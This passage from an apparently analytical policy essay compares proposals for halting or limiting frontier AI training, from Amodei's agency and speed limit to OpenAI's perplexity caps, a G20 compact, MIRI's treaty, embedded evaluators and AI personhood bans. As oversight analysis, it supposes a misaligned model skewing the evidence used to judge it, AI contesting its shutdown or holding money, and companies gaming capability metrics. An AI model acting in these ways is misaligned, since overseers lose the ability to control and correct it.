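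A qualified agency would also hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but came to prefer these thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh says this comes close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

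In the United States, the president normally nominates agency heads, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss most of them. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. If Trump did sign a bill that year, he would nominate the agency's first head. Someone who shares David Sacks's opinions could hold that job and follow every rule without ever finding a risk unacceptable.

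An official who took the danger seriously might also hesitate for fear of China, as JD Vance did when Ross Douthat asked him about a pause. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The plan has some protection against a weak federal agency. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should primarily be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Suppose a federal agency and two states could each halt a training run, and each independently had a 30 percent chance of being led by someone who wouldn't. The chance that all three would fail to act is 2.7 percent. If federal law took the power away from the states, the chance of failure would be 30 percent. States would first have to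 pass stronger laws, because California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt training. The three might also not fail independently, since one set of misleading test results could fool them all.

A fair process also takes time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Hearings and appeals could easily last longer than the training run. In similar cases, courts issue a short-term emergency order and hold the hearing afterwards, and an AI agency would probably need to do the same.

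Amodei's "speed limit" relies less on anyone's judgement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure.

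A fixed wait slows development most when progress is fastest. If each new model takes 120 days to build, a company can produce about three a year. A 14-day wait cuts that to 2.7 and a 90-day wait to 1.7. If AI has shortened the work to 20 days, the company could produce 18 a year without a wait, about 11 with the short one and 3.3 with the long one. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A wait also applies unless somebody lifts it, so an official who does nothing doesn't weaken it. But a sympathetic official could still rule that a new model wasn't "significantly" more capable and so didn't have to wait.

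Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, and says the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by then. The decision is still his, and he told readers not to trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because even one company defecting could put the public at risk.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

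Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would have companies show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the labs would agree on this among themselves.

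The proposed metric is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model, before later stages of training, predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations.

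Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had fallen only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore reflect large differences in ability, so a limit based on loss would need very exact measurement.

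Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. He also showed that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Most of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A cap on perplexity would have treated the two models the same. Kaplan warned that a cap would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

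Because of the comparability problem he raises, a company near a limit could quite easily make its model look less capable by choosing test code that is harder to predict. It would have a reason to do so, although companies usually want their models to look as capable as possible. An outside body could fix this by holding a single secret test for everyone, but that would not solve the problem about reinforcement learning.

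The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI names no outside verifier or government overseer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost", but he is right about enforcement. A chief executive who trusted his company's AI and wanted to give it more power could declare the safeguards sufficient, and no outsider would have the authority to overrule him.

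### Burnham's compact and an enforced halt

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

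Each government would decide for itself how to apply such principles. The G20 works by consensus, so one member that wants to go faster can weaken the text or refuse to sign. The United States and Britain both refused to sign in Paris in 2025. Governments that sign could still disagree about what "control" means, since a supporter of handover could say that people remain in control when they have freely chosen to let an AI govern them.

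The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to enforce a halt on everyone. Its governance researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the draft is about how each could check on the other.

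Such a treaty would have a large advantage over a law like Amodei's, which requires somebody to notice a danger and act. The treaty would make large training runs illegal from the start, so an official who did nothing out of laziness or timidity would leave the ban in place. Two rival governments would also be watching each other, so a leader who favoured AI in one of them would still have to hide a project from the other.

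But the inspectors would become some of the most powerful people in the world. If they protected one secret project while stopping every rival, the result would be close to ideal for a misaligned AI. The treaty's members would also have to decide when to end the halt, and anyone who wanted AI to take over would focus on influencing that decision.

### Comparing the chains of decision

Where a proposal doesn't name an office, the table gives whoever would ordinarily hold it.

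| Plan | Who decides | Who appoints them | Who can override them | Who sees the evidence | If they favour acceleration or handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company leaders | Boards and shareholders | Boards | The company and its auditors | Training continues |
| Employees' letter | Governments, once the tools exist | Voters or ruling parties | Not settled | Whoever runs the tools | The tools go unused |
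| Amodei's law | A federal agency | The president, usually with the Senate | Courts, Congress and the president; states can be stricter | The agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency approves the run, but a state or court might not |
| OpenAI's limits | Each company | Its board | Nobody outside | The company | The company declares its safeguards sufficient |
| Manchester Compact | Each government | Its voters or rulers | No other government | Independent checkers and whoever receives disclosures | The government signs and does little |
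| Enforced halt | A coalition led by the US and China | Member governments | A leading member that quits | Inspectors | A member leaves, or hides a project while its rivals stay stopped |

In the first five rows, a captured decision-maker usually does nothing, which leaves the world much as it would be without the plan. Under the enforced halt, however, inspectors could create a monopoly, and bargaining in Congress could introduce the same flaw into Amodei's law.

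Congress might give the agency its blocking power but, to win votes, also forbid states to regulate advanced AI and protect approved models from lawsuits. A sympathetic official who approved a model would then also stop California from restricting it and its victims from suing. This bargain is plausible, since Mowshowitz says that new proposals for overriding state laws at least offer something in return. He would allow only the narrowest version of it, and the risk of such an official holding these powers is a good reason to agree with him.

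Under Amodei's plan, the agency that chooses which organizations may test models could license only friendly ones. It could also apply its thresholds selectively, the same danger that Lutnick's letter raised in June.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks already saw safety rules that way when he worked at the White House. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) likewise describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic.

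The fear is reasonable because, as Vance argued in Paris, rules can favour incumbents. An agency that needs experts will also probably hire some from the big companies, and those experts may want to go back.

But some of the details don't fit Sacks's charge. A company looking for protection would normally want one national rule in place of fifty, and immunity for anyone who followed it, and Amodei asks for neither. Capability thresholds would also bind the leading companies first, and competitors could catch up while a leader waited for approval. A fair test of the charge would be whether Anthropic still supports a bill after Congress has added terms that hurt the company.

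Sacks is worried about companies that use the agency against their competitors. Someone who sided with an AI might not care which company won, but would want the agency to leave that AI running and perhaps to go after the people investigating it. Exempting small developers would address much of Sacks's complaint but do nothing about an official who believes that machines should govern. Abolishing the agency would please Sacks, but it would also help that official, who would no longer need to block its work.

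The two kinds of capture coincide when a company earns most of its money from a model that turns out to be misaligned. The company's lobbyists would protect the model for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What embedded evaluators can find

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

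The evaluators' right to publish matters because one official can bury their findings if they report only to an agency. A public report reaches state governments, journalists and rival companies at once, any of whom may act. The arrangement has already made an uncomfortable finding public, METR's report in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

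Evaluators would be good at catching a company that says one thing and does another, or a manager who ignores a warning, but they can't stop a training run. They are also there because the companies invited them, which is why Amodei wants a law to require their presence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

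Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work on site. But examiners can grow too close to the banks they inspect, and American regulators rotate lead examiners partly for that reason. METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both. Six people also can't read everything that a company full of AI agents produces. If they use the company's own model to sort through it and that model is misaligned, it would help choose the evidence used to judge it.

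### Reports on how much AI is deciding

In its report on handoff, Apollo Research asks for reports from companies. These could show that a company has slowly stopped making its own decisions, which an inspector looking for a dangerous model would miss. Officials could see the trend while people at the company still knew how to do the work.

The figures would need careful definition, because a company with a lower figure can have given its AI more control. At one company, an AI might write 90 percent of the safety tests while people choose what to test and read every failure. At another, it might write only half the tests but decide which failures count. A useful report would therefore say who can approve a training run, how often people overrule the AI, and what happens when they do.

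Companies would be reporting on themselves, quite possibly with AI drafting the reports. The information also wouldn't change regulators' values, so a regulator who favoured handing control to AI could welcome a rise in the reported numbers.

### Going to court

On November 12, non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

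Courts let people outside both government and the companies start a case, and no plan in the table gives them a comparable power. Even if every regulator in Washington wanted the AI to stay on, a judge might still have to hear the arguments. Lawsuits also make documents public, as happened with the slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

This suit faces several obstacles. California's main unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the harm lies in the future. A judge would also have to decide how dangerous unreleased systems are, mostly on evidence from the companies that own them. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, and companies could develop several generations of models before the appeals end. Courts are likely to be more useful for enforcing a clear statute than for ordering a halt without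 one.

### Laws against legal personhood for AI

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing it. A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue, so without such laws a sympathetic judge might let an AI contest its shutdown or hold money that nobody else controls.

There is a serious argument against banning AI personhood. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs some basic private rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. An AI that could get things lawfully would have more to lose from a fight with people. The proposal works best if the AI isn't yet strong enough to win that fight, and a ban on personhood rules it out in advance.

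The bans also leave gaps. An official could still renew an AI's contract, follow its advice or refuse to switch it off. A state's ban doesn't bind the federal government. A legislature could also protect AIs from deletion without calling them persons, as it protects animals from cruelty. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would close one more gap by barring AI from owning property or serving as a company director. But the company that owns an AI is already a legal person, so its lawyers can fight a shutdown order without claiming any rights for the AI.
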